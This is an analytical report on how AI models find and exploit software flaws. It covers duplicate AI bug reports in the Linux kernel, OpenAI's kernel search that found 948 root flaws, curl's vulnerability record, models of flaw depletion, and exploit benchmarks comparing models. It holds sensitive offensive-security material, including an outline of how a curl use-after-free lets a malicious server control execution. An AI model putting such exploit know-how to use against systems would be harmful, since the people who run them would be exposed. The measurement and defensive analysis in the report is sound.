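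Finding those extra flaws helps most against attackers who use the same weaker models, which are cheap and available to anyone. It helps less against an attacker with the strongest model. If that model would have missed the disabled permission checks anyway, repairing them doesn't reduce the number of flaws the attacker can use. The benefit is somewhat larger if the attacker runs the model repeatedly, because it may find a flaw on a later run that it missed earlier.

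Copies of one model may also waste effort by searching the same places. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started building a game at the same moment gave their work the same name. The 45 agents searching for flaws used a forum to specialise. A defender with a single model can get some of the variety that several models would provide by assigning each run different files or a different type of flaw to look for.

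Better instructions can help stronger models more than weaker ones. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that the weakest models gained most from a good harness, but when Nohl split one long instruction into several focused ones, the number of findings nearly doubled for Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 and rose by only 42% for Gemma. Nohl's counts are weaker evidence because they include unconfirmed findings, but they are a reason not to assume that a better harness will let a weaker defending model catch up when the attacker has one too.

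## The Linux kernel: the same flaws reported by many people

In Echo's test, three models searched the same code and mostly found different flaws. But in 2026, the developers of the kernel of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, kept getting reports of the same flaws from different people using AI.

### Duplicates every day

The kernel project has a private mailing list where anyone can report a flaw to a small security team before it becomes public. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer (a developer responsible for part of the code), as saying that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Over the next year that rose to about ten a week, an increase he attributes entirely to "AI slop", or worthless machine-written reports. Since the start of 2026 the list has received five to ten reports a day, or 35 to 70 a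 week. Most of these are correct, and the team has had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

Tarreau also said that, for the first time, the list was receiving duplicate reports every day, often from people who had found the same bug with slightly different tools.

Clemens Lang of Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, noticed the same thing. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a public security mailing list, Lang (2026) wrote that several independent groups using AI had reported the same issue during its embargo, the period when everyone who knows about a flaw agrees to keep quiet until a fix is ready. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a leading kernel maintainer, replied that different groups were reporting the same kernel issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In the 2017 studies of human researchers, a second researcher rarely found the same flaw,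 even within three months.

Douglas Bagnall works on Samba, which lets Linux and Windows computers share files. In the same discussion, he gave the only estimate of how common duplicates are, writing that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs are reported more than once (Bagnall, 2026). The comparable figure in the 2017 Harvard study was 12.7%. Bagnall's figure is an impression from one project, so the difference is only a rough sign of how much has changed.

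Bagnall added that the invalid reports all seem to be wrong in different ways. So for Samba, a second report of the same flaw is a good sign that the first was correct. This may not be true elsewhere, since Echo's filter removed several findings that all three of its models had reported.

### Treating AI finds as already public

On 17 May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads kernel development, drew attention to new rules for reporting flaws and wrote that the flood of AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable" (quoted in GamingOnLinux, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, maintainers were spending their time sorting duplicates and pointing people to fixes that the project had merged weeks earlier. Some of the duplicates therefore came from people searching old code, and these duplicates don't show how many flaws remain in the current version.

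According to the new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers tend to find the same flaws at once when they use AI, "often on the same day". The project now generally treats such flaws as already public. Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* explains that people should report them directly to the maintainers of the affected code, with evidence that the bug is reproducible and ideally a tested patch. The private list is still available for serious flaws that attackers can exploit.

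Torvalds reasons that anyone who finds a bug with AI should expect that somebody else has found it too. Handling it on a private list then wastes effort without keeping it secret. A private list also makes duplicate reports more likely, because people can't see what others have reported. Jacob Bachmeyer had similarly argued in the April discussion that any model will probably give a similar answer to the next person who asks a similar question.

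But a flaw that several people have found is still unknown to most attackers, and all of them can learn where to look from a public report. Bagnall pointed out that AI makes it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement. That makes it more important for users to receive the repair at the same time, at least as protection against opportunistic attackers with little skill. He thought the right policy might depend on how people install updates. Some engineers at his company seem to spend all their time planning upgrades to one large system, while their own workstations update many programs automatically.

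A flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, supports the case for keeping some flaws secret for a while. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security firm Calif found this critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol, and that another firm, Wiz, found it independently. By Torvalds's reasoning, the flaw was no longer secret. Yet the firms and PHP's maintainers worked on it for about two months, and companies including Cloudflare helped prepare protections before the details became public.

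Open-source projects may struggle to keep such secrets even without AI, because anyone can read their code changes. iTNews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes how the embargo on a kernel flaw called Dirty Frag ended prematurely in May 2026. A developer known as Trevor, who had not heard of the embargo, had found the flaw by reading a public code change. Trevor said no AI was involved.

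### Why many searchers collide

Frequent duplicate reports are compatible with the low overlap in Echo's test. Many more people are searching the kernel for flaws, and many use the same few models, so their findings overlap more than those of Echo's three different models.

Duplicate reports become more likely as more people look for flaws, even if any two of them find few of the same ones. Two people form one pair, but 50 people form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and any pair can produce a duplicate.

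In an invented example, a kernel has 100 easy flaws and 4,000 hard ones. Each person has a 6% chance of finding any particular easy flaw and a 0.1% chance of finding any particular hard one. Each person therefore finds ten flaws on average, six easy and four hard. The number that two people are expected to share is

100 × 0.06² + 4,000 × 0.001² ≈ 0.36,

which is less than 4% of what each of them finds. If n people search independently, and each has a probability p of finding a flaw, the chance that at least two of them find it is

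1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

With 50 people, this is 81% for an easy flaw and about 0.1% for a hard one. The table gives the expected results for groups of different sizes, assuming nobody fixes any flaws during the search.

| People searching | Different flaws found | Found by two or more people | Share found by two or more | Hard flaws that nobody found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.4 | 2% | 3,992 |
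| 10 | 86 | 12 | 14% | 3,960 |
| 50 | 291 | 86 | 29% | 3,805 |
| 200 | 825 | 170 | 21% | 3,275 |

With 50 people, 29% of the flaws found have more than one finder, which is close to Bagnall's estimate for Samba. Nearly all of these duplicates are easy flaws. About 95% of the hard flaws are still undiscovered, so a maintainer who sees many duplicates cannot conclude that few flaws remain. With 200 people, the share of duplicates falls because they have found all the easy flaws, and most of their new finds are hard flaws that only one person has found.

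The real kernel also seems to have a large supply of flaws. TechSpot (2026) reports that each release used to fix about 500 catalogued vulnerabilities and that the number has risen to nearly 2,000 as AI searching has spread. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) quotes the Linux news site Phoronix as saying that most of these are low priority, often in old or obscure drivers (the code that operates particular pieces of hardware).

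### OpenAI's search of the kernel

After months of these reports, OpenAI searched the kernel in mid-October 2026 with a non-public model. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports 948 flaws that let someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine gain "root", or complete control of it. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, describes the model only as an unreleased OpenAI cyber model. Other reports disagree on whether it was GPT-5.6 Cyber or GPT-6 Cyber.

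According to *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* (Antipov, 2026), AI agents first chose 5,034 places to examine, covering 2.8 million lines, or about 7% of the code. In 12 hours they found 2,308 possible flaws. The system then wrote test programs and ran them in virtual machines equipped to detect memory errors, which confirmed 1,724 of the flaws in 30 hours. It lacked either the time or the right conditions to test the rest.

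Agents then tried to build exploits for the confirmed flaws, and 1,169 of the exploits gained root. Removing duplicates left the 948 distinct flaws. The whole run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 for each flaw with a working exploit.

In an early run, 20 of 200 successful attacks gained root through a different flaw from the one they were built to exploit, so OpenAI tightened its checks. People also reviewed the flaws and proposed patches before sending them to the kernel's maintainers.

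All these attacks require access to an account on the machine, so an attacker on the internet would first need another way in. The exploits worked on ordinary versions of Linux with standard protections, but OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) reports that only 21 of them worked in the set-up Google uses for kernelCTF, a hacking competition. That set-up is hardened and exposes less of the kernel to attack. An owner who removes unneeded features can therefore block most of these attacks without repairing each flaw. But 21 is a large number, since competitors had demonstrated only 26 such exploits there in all of 2026.

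### What the public discussion of a third of the flaws means

Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, notes that a third of the flaws were being publicly discussed. The figures don't establish that other people found all of these independently, so we can't use that share to measure how much of the restricted model's work users of public models could duplicate.

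Antipov reports that by the end of OpenAI's ten-day study, maintainers had fixed 61 of the flaws in the main version of the kernel, patches were ready for another 43, and people were publicly discussing 299. Antipov does not say who raised those 299 first. OpenAI had sent the maintainers hundreds of reports and patches, and under the new rules people generally report AI-found flaws publicly. Much of the discussion could therefore have been about OpenAI's own reports.

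At most 403 of the 948 flaws (43%) could have been publicly known already. That is the total for the three groups if no flaw belongs to more than one. Even if other people had found all 403 first, the other 545 would have had no public discussion, patch or fix. Someone might still have known about some of those 545 and reported them privately or kept them for an attack.

Earlier searchers also did not miss all of the 948 flaws. Some may have already been found and been waiting for a repair, as many AI-found flaws were in 2026.

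### What a stronger model finds after the duplicates

Duplicate reports give little information about flaws that public models cannot find. If the invented kernel had another 500 flaws that only a restricted model could recognise, the table would show the same number of duplicates.

OpenAI's earlier searches roughly show how much a stronger model adds. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's security programme had produced 24 exploits that gained root on Linux. Fikar's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* reports that the October model found about five times as many flaws of this kind as GPT-5.6 Sol had in July, even though maintainers had been fixing the kernel in between. That puts the July total at about 190. Except for any flaws that developers added after July, a defender relying on the July search would therefore have left at least about 760 of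 the 948 flaws (about 80%) in the kernel.

OpenAI concludes that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, but a larger budget or a better harness may account for part of the fivefold increase. The October search still shows that a well-funded searcher with a restricted model could find hundreds of usable flaws in code that many people were already searching with public models.

It also weakens the case for treating every AI-found flaw as public. Torvalds's reasoning applies well to flaws that anyone can find with a public model. If only a restricted model can find a flaw, an open report tells attackers with weaker models about a flaw they could not have found themselves. The exception for serious, exploitable flaws would cover some of these cases, but a maintainer cannot easily tell from a report whether a public model could have found the flaw.

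## curl: whether heavily searched code runs out of flaws

OpenAI's agents examined only about 7% of the Linux kernel, so flaws could easily remain in the rest. A single search can cover all of curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. curl has about 176,000 lines of code and perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Many people were looking for flaws in it long before AI made searching easy. If searching can use up a program's flaws, curl should be one of the first programs where we see that happen.

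### The searches before Mythos Preview

curl's developers have long run several code-analysis programs on it, and Google fuzzes it continuously. By September 2025 the analysis programs had nothing left to report. That month a batch of AI-assisted reports arrived, which led to 50 fixes for bugs that the older tools had missed, according to the Swedish electronics news site etn.se.

Three AI products then did much of the searching: AISLE's system, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, estimates in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that these tools led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of the bugs were vulnerabilities.

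Outsiders were also sending in reports, and in 2025 so many were worthless that curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. From March, nearly every report still came from someone using AI, but most were accurate. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg 2026, *The pressure*).

### Five findings, one vulnerability

Anthropic had offered Stenberg access to Mythos Preview, but he never got it. Instead, someone with access scanned curl and sent him the results on 6 May. The scan covered 178,000 lines and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

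curl's security team spent several hours on the five and accepted one, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives, because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The team classed the last as an ordinary bug with no effect on security. The scan also turned up other ordinary bugs, about twenty in all, with hardly any false alarms.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. He saw no evidence that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than the earlier tools, though he said it might be slightly better and might do better on other code. He also noted that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, since each search removes some of them.

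Mythos Preview had just found 271 flaws in Firefox. One explanation for its different result on curl is that curl is small and unusually well maintained. Its developers have rewritten each line about four times on average. They also use shared functions for risky operations, and these functions limit the size of buffers and numbers, which prevents many memory errors.

The other explanation is that the search was short. Copies of the model read the files, and the model then checked each suspected flaw by rereading the code. By contrast, Mozilla's harness let the model write and run tests, and Anthropic's search of OpenBSD used about a thousand runs.

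curl's later record strongly supports this second explanation. The project's official list, curl's *CVEs*, gives the version in which each flaw first appeared. All nine flaws that curl published on 2 September 2026 date from version 8.14.0 or earlier, and that version came out in May 2025. They were therefore all in the code that Mythos Preview scanned. Two of them were use-after-free errors, although the scan had reported no memory errors at all.

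The code thus contained at least ten vulnerabilities in May, and the scan found one. Eight of the other nine were of low severity, so the model may have detected some of them but left them out as too minor to report. Even so, the scan's result is weak evidence of how many flaws curl had left, or of how many the model could have found with more runs and a way to test suspected flaws.

### Curl's record through the rest of 2026

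The number of vulnerabilities rose sharply after the scan. The table combines Stenberg's release notes with his counts of flaws awaiting publication.

| Release | New vulnerabilities | Total in curl's history |
|---|---|---|
| 8.18.0, January | 6 | 176 |
| 8.19.0, March | 4 | 180 |
| 8.20.0, April | 8 | 188 |
| 8.21.0, June | 18 | 206 |
| 8.22.0, September | 9 | 215 |
| 8.23.0, October | About 24 | About 239 |
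| Next release, due 9 December | About 19 | About 258 |

curl had published about nine in the whole of 2025. September's lower figure is not a sign of depletion, because the exhausted maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July, as Stenberg explains. The 24 for October come from Stenberg's newsletter of 9 October 2026, which calls them a record for one release cycle, even though the cycle was two weeks shorter than usual.

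AISLE has found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or person. A security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits, apparently using OpenAI's models, spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues. The maintainers had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability by Stenberg's newsletter of 12 June 2026.

The most serious find came on 15 September from Luna Tong at Anthropic, who used OSS Scanner, the company's service for searching open-source projects. The flaw, curl's first of high severity since October 2023, is a use-after-free that a malicious server can trigger when someone uploads data to it. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer. curl ends the transfer but keeps a pointer (a stored memory address) to the record that described it.

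After the application releases that record, curl can write new data from the server into the same memory and then read it as the old record. The record includes the address of a function for curl to call, so the server can control what curl runs next.

A real attack would be difficult. The upload has to be about 135 kilobytes, the attacker's code has to fit into about 23 bytes, and the attack depends on the layout of memory, which varies between systems. In a post that precedes *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg expects most attempts to end in a crash. That is why curl did not rate the flaw critical.

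curl then joined the OSS Scanner programme, and on 5 November Anthropic sent it 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Another 25 low-severity findings had arrived by the time of Stenberg's newsletter of 5 December 2026, but the maintainers put them off until after the release.

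Even after searches by AISLE, OpenAI's tools and Mythos Preview, and hundreds of outside reports, another search found curl's worst flaw in three years. Stenberg does not think Anthropic has said which model the scanner uses. The search may have succeeded because of a stronger model, a better harness or more runs.

### Sparse or dense

Whether repairs use up a program's flaws depends on how many there are. The security expert Dan Geer asked whether flaws are sparse or dense. Removing one flaw of six makes a program noticeably safer, but removing one of six thousand makes almost no difference. In a 2014 talk, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, Geer proposed that the US government buy every flaw on offer and publish it, which would be worthwhile only if flaws are sparse. Bruce Schneier raised the same question that year in an essay on whether the government should keep flaws secret, and thought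 flaws were probably plentiful.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied whether OpenBSD was running out of flaws over a period of seven and a half years and fifteen releases. They separated flaws already in the code when the study began from those introduced later. This matters because flaws in new code can keep the total number of reports steady while the old code improves. Flaws in the old code made up 62% of the reported vulnerabilities, and people reported them less often over time.

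That is evidence of depletion, but the fall was slow. The median lifetime of these old flaws, counted from the start of the study, was at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter also could not measure how hard people were searching, and reports could also have fallen because people lost interest. The OpenBSD crash bug that Mythos Preview found entered the code in 1998, so it survived nearly all of the period they studied and another 20 years.

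Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, suggests using the age of newly found flaws to measure how close code is to running out of them. If tools had already found nearly everything, the only flaws left to report would be ones developers had just added. As of April, neither the average age nor the number of bug fixes had begun to fall.

Later data are more mixed. At the end of 2024, the median curl vulnerability had been in the code for about seven years. For the 21 most recent entries on curl's list in early September 2026, the median was a little over three years. But five of the 21 were more than ten years old, and one dated from 2001, which suggests that curl was not close to running out of old flaws.

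The answer also depends on which flaws count. Low-severity flaws in curl look dense. curl has hundreds of options that programs can combine in practically unlimited ways, and Stenberg complains that AI models keep finding combinations that misbehave but nobody would use. The maintainers have begun to reject such reports, so the autumn counts would have been higher under the old standard. High-severity flaws look sparse, since all that searching found only one in three years.

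An attacker with a slightly stronger model gains little from curl's many low-severity flaws. The important question is whether curl contains another flaw like September's, which we can't tell from the number of low-severity ones.

### What it costs to repeat a leader's search

In *Fuzzing* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk measured how the number of bugs found grows with computing effort. They ran two leading fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs for more than four years of processor time in total. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs, but finding a steadily growing number of new bugs in the same time took exponentially more machines.

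Both results follow if each flaw is much harder to find than the one before. Suppose one machine can find a program's easiest flaw in a day, but finding the next flaw in a day takes two machines, the one after that takes four, and so on. Then 512 machines find about ten flaws in a day. Finding an eleventh on the same day takes 1,024 machines, and a twelfth takes 2,048.

If a leader finds ten flaws using 512 machines for a day, a defender can find roughly the same ten with 512 machines in a day or 256 in two days. The defender does not need to know what the leader found, because the easiest flaws turn up in almost any sufficiently long search. The leader has to double its computing for each additional flaw, so with the same tool and eight times the defender's computing, it would be only about three flaws ahead. Chance would make the two lists differ somewhat, mainly among the hardest flaws.

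This is good news for a defender that has less money but the same tool. But if the leader has a better model that finds every flaw with an eighth of the effort, the leader is again about three flaws ahead. The lead can be much bigger if the better model makes the hard flaws easier by a larger factor, or finds some that the defender's model never would. In the coverage formula from the OpenBSD tests, flaws that the defender's model would never find have a p of zero for the defender.

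A new kind of tool may also find flaws easily at first, even in code that older tools have already searched heavily. AI tools found hundreds of bugs in curl within months, after it had been fuzzed for years. Anthropic's 45 cooperating agents found flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout their search, with no sign of the exponential rise in effort that Böhme and Falk saw in fuzzing.

### When both sides search more

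In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe model what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Their model of software flaws predicts that growing investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. Their simple model of ground invasions shows the same pattern.

A simplified version shows why. Say a program has N flaws and each side, searching separately, finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use a flaw that it has found and the defender has not, so the expected number of usable flaws is

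N × p × (1 − p).

When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so nearly everything the attacker finds is usable. At that stage, more searching gives the attacker more usable flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has usually already repaired whatever the attacker finds. The table shows this for 100 flaws. In the last column, ten of the 100 are flaws that only the attacker's model can recognise.

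| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws, equal models | Usable flaws, if the defender's model cannot recognise ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 |

When attacker and defender have equally capable models, the danger almost disappears if both search enough, but when the attacker's model is stronger, the danger levels off at about ten flaws, however much the defender spends. The danger therefore almost disappears only if the defender can find every kind of flaw that the attacker can, both sides increase their searching together, the defender promptly fixes what it finds, and the code has a finite number of flaws and gains no new ones. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it similarly forecast that attackers could gain in the short term if labs release models carelessly, but that defenders should gain in the long term.

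Between April 2019 and late 2024, curl's bounty programme received 477 reports, of which 15.4% were valid vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg. In April 2026 the share was 15% to 16%, although reports were arriving several times as fast. If curl had nearly run out of flaws, the share should have dropped. But AI had also made the reports more accurate, which could hide some of the decline in flaws left to find.

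For low-severity flaws, curl seems to be in the early phase, where more searching by both sides gives attackers more to use. For high-severity flaws, it may be in the later phase, but this is much less certain. It is based on a single find, and curl's records include only flaws that people reported, whereas an attacker who had found a serious one would have kept quiet.

### New code brings new flaws

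Repairs compete with new mistakes. If developers add a flaws a month and searchers find a share s of those present each month, the number stops changing when additions equal removals, at

a / s.

If a program gains two new flaws a month and defenders find 10% of its undiscovered flaws each month, the number still undiscovered settles at about 20. Doubling the rate of discovery halves that to about ten. The number never reaches zero, and defenders have had the least time to find the newest flaws.

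curl changes quickly. In a little over three weeks in the autumn, its developers made more than 200 bug fixes, and any fix can introduce another mistake. Of the 21 recent entries on its list, two had arrived with version 8.18.0, released in January 2026, and curl published them that June. Each announcement of repairs also prompts many researchers to have their models look for similar mistakes, or for something the repair missed.

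AI can also reduce the number of flaws added. curl's developers use AI reviewers on proposed changes, and Stenberg says these regularly catch problems before the code is merged. Checking every change with a good model lowers a, while scanning only finished releases can only raise s.

### New methods expose other kinds of flaws

A search can exhaust only the kinds of flaws it can detect. About 40% of the curl vulnerabilities found by the end of 2024 resulted from its use of C, a language that does not prevent memory errors. Of the 81 vulnerabilities that the maintainers had confirmed in 2026 by November, 14 (17%) were of this kind. That is still several times the historical average of two or three a year, so memory errors had not run out. Their share fell because AI had increased the discovery of other flaws even more.

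Many of those others are logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should obey but does not crash. For example, one flaw on curl's list let a user get past a login check. Because crash tests cannot confirm such bugs, Anthropic had focused its earlier searches on memory errors.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), by Fleischer, Matrosov, Carlini and Nasr, is about this gap. An oracle here is any automatic way to tell that something has gone wrong, such as checking for a crash. Logic bugs often break unwritten rules, so a searcher has to work out what the code should do before it can notice that the code does something else.

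The team tested four methods on 21 known logic bugs in four programs, including the database SQLite. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that the model received the faulty code but not the repair. It could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs. A bug counted as found if any input gave different results in the faulty and repaired versions. The table shows how many of the 21 bugs Claude Mythos 5 found with each method.

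| Method | Given only the code | Also told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code and testing ideas | 11 | 20 |
| Arguing informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution (working out which inputs lead where) | 0 | 13, but the tool confirmed only 2 |

The older techniques found none of the 21 bugs by themselves, even with a strong model directing them. A program could pass any amount of fuzzing and still contain them all. But the set is small, and the researchers could check findings by comparing them with the repaired version, which isn't available when searching for unknown bugs. In a separate search without known answers, they found new logic bugs, including in macOS, the Rust compiler and the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run in the kernel.

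Stronger models also found many more of the bugs. Given only the code and using the best method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found fifteen. If a defender had searched with Opus 4.5 and fixed what it found, Mythos 5.2 would still have found at least ten more. If the defender had used Mythos 5, a much closer predecessor, Mythos 5.2 would still have found at least four more. For this kind of flaw, a model one generation ahead can still find several that its predecessor missed, even in code that has been fuzzed for years.

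With the best method, the model found nearly twice as many flaws when it was told the rule, which suggests that the main difficulty was working out what the code should do. Three of Mythos Preview's five findings on curl failed in a similar way, because they described behaviour that the documentation already covered. Developers usually know the intended behaviour better than an attacker does, and they can write it down and have a model check the code against it. In this test, that would have helped a defender more than upgrading from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. An open-source project that publishes its rules gives attackers the same help, so it has to run the check before it releases the code.

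## Exploit tests: from finding a flaw to building an attack

Most of the flaws found in curl in 2026 would be of little use to an attacker. The remaining danger depends on how many flaws a defender leaves and how many of those an attacker can turn into working exploits. AI models have often differed more in how well they build exploits than in how well they find flaws.

### Why a flaw is not yet an attack

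A memory error usually lets an attacker do only something small, such as overwrite a few bytes, and the attacker has to build on that to take control.

Several protections make it harder to turn a flaw into an attack. Operating systems load programs at random places in memory, so an attacker doesn't know where anything is. Compilers can place a secret value next to sensitive data, and the program stops if that value has changed. V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome, keeps each page's objects in a walled-off area of memory called the heap sandbox. Getting past each protection can add a link to the exploit chain.

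Some flaws are also hard to trigger reliably. Many flaws in operating-system kernels appear only when two operations overlap with precise timing, which the attacker cannot fully control.

### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, but Carlini and colleagues report that it produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, released two months later, it produced working exploits 181 times and came close in another 29 attempts.

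The 181 are successful attempts, not distinct flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes a later version of the test, in which the model starts from one of 50 groups of crashes and must work out which crash is most useful. A few very useful flaws could therefore account for most successes. That version also leaves out the browser's own sandbox, so a success is not a takeover of Firefox.

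In another of Anthropic's tests, the model has to find the flaw as well. It gets one attempt at each of about 7,000 points where open-source programs accept outside data. Anthropic grades the worst crash it causes on each attempt from level 1 (a basic crash) to level 5 (full control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases, level 2 in about 100 and level 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and a handful at levels 3 and 4, and it reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

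Mythos Preview caused roughly two to four times as many crashes as the older models, depending on whether the older models' level 1 figures include the level 2 cases. Only Mythos Preview reached level 5, which it did ten times.

Mythos Preview also failed to exploit some of the flaws it found. One was in a virtual machine monitor, the software that cloud companies use to run many customers' virtual computers on one physical machine. The flaw lets a malicious customer write to the host machine's memory. Carlini and colleagues say an attacker could easily crash the host this way, but the model could not build a working exploit.

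By September, Anthropic's leading models found flaws about equally often but still differed in how well they exploited them. Anthropic had narrowed the five-level test to about 830 entry points where a crash was known to be possible. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all found a flaw in 79% to 80% of attempts, but they reached the top level 17, 13 and 4 times, respectively. Chance could easily explain the difference between 17 and 13, but probably not the one between 17 and 4.

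This is good evidence that two models can be equal at finding flaws and unequal at exploiting them, but it does not show that they find the same flaws. The test also could not reveal a difference in finding ability if few of the remaining entry points contain a flaw that any model could find.

### ExploitBench: 41 flaws with the protections on

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, each with a description and the patch that repairs it, so the models did not have to find the flaws themselves. Automatic checks recorded which of 16 steps a model completed, from running the faulty code to executing its own commands. V8's normal protections were on, including the heap sandbox and random memory addresses. Each model had three runs per flaw, each with up to 300 rounds of thinking and using a tool.

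The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, with which some of the models reached each stage in their best run.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the heap sandbox | Got past the heap sandbox | Ran its own commands | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex tool | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
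| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |

All these models could trigger many of the flaws, but only Mythos Preview regularly got past the heap sandbox. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 21 full successes for Mythos Preview instead of 18, because its total includes a second set of runs in which the harness prompted models to keep going. Even a full success is like controlling one browser tab while still inside the browser's outer sandbox.

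The Decoder points out that GPT-5.5's runs with Codex cost about a twelfth as much as Mythos Preview's, and suggests that OpenAI might close the gap by spending more on computing. Lee and Brumley's results give little support to this. The weaker models' runs stalled with widely varying amounts of budget left, rather than mostly running out. When GPT-5.5 was urged to continue, it gained some control inside the heap sandbox with 22 flaws, up from 13, but it got past the sandbox with only one, down from two.

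Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser flaws, read Mythos Preview's attempts and compared the model to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. For one flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that almost always worked, which matters because an attacker may get only one chance. The exploit used an approach that Lee and another expert had dismissed as too complex.

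### ExploitGym: what protections do to a lead

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received an input that triggers it and had two hours to run code that the system should have forbidden. The standard protections were off in the main test. Wang and colleagues then turned them on and retested each model on the flaws it had exploited.

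| Model | Exploited the given flaw, protections off | Still succeeded, protections on | Gained control through any flaw, protections off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 65 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 11 |

Some of the 898 flaws can never give an attacker control. Wang and colleagues told Epoch AI that they think 60% to 70% of the 898 can when the protections are off. By that estimate, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

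The protections stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits, 83% of GPT-5.5's, 94% of GPT-5.4's and all of the other models', which increased Mythos Preview's relative lead. It had 1.3 times as many exploits as GPT-5.5 with the protections off and 2.1 times as many with them on. Its lead over GPT-5.4 grew from about 3 times as many to 15 times as many.

A stronger model's lead grows in this way when an attack requires several steps in a row to succeed. Suppose a strong model completes each step 90% of the time and a weak one 70%. The strong model is then 1.3 times as likely to complete a single step. It is 3.5 times as likely to complete five steps (0.9⁵, or 59%, against 0.7⁵, or 17%), and about 12 times as likely to complete ten. Real steps vary in difficulty, and one barrier may stop a weaker model almost every time, as ExploitBench showed.

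Which model exploits more flaws also depends on the target. In the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 exploited 22 flaws and Mythos Preview 12. With the protections on, GPT-5.5 exploited 8 and Mythos Preview 3. Overall, GPT-5.5 exploited 91 of the 157 flaws that Mythos Preview exploited, so a defender who repaired only the flaws GPT-5.5 could exploit would have left the other 66 (42%) unrepaired.

The last column of the table may matter more to an attacker, who doesn't care which flaw an attack uses. Models often gained control through a flaw other than the one they were given, usually because they noticed a more useful one nearby. When these successes are counted, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks to 8%. But the test uses old versions of programs, and the models may have remembered some of their published flaws. Software with current patches would have fewer other flaws to exploit.

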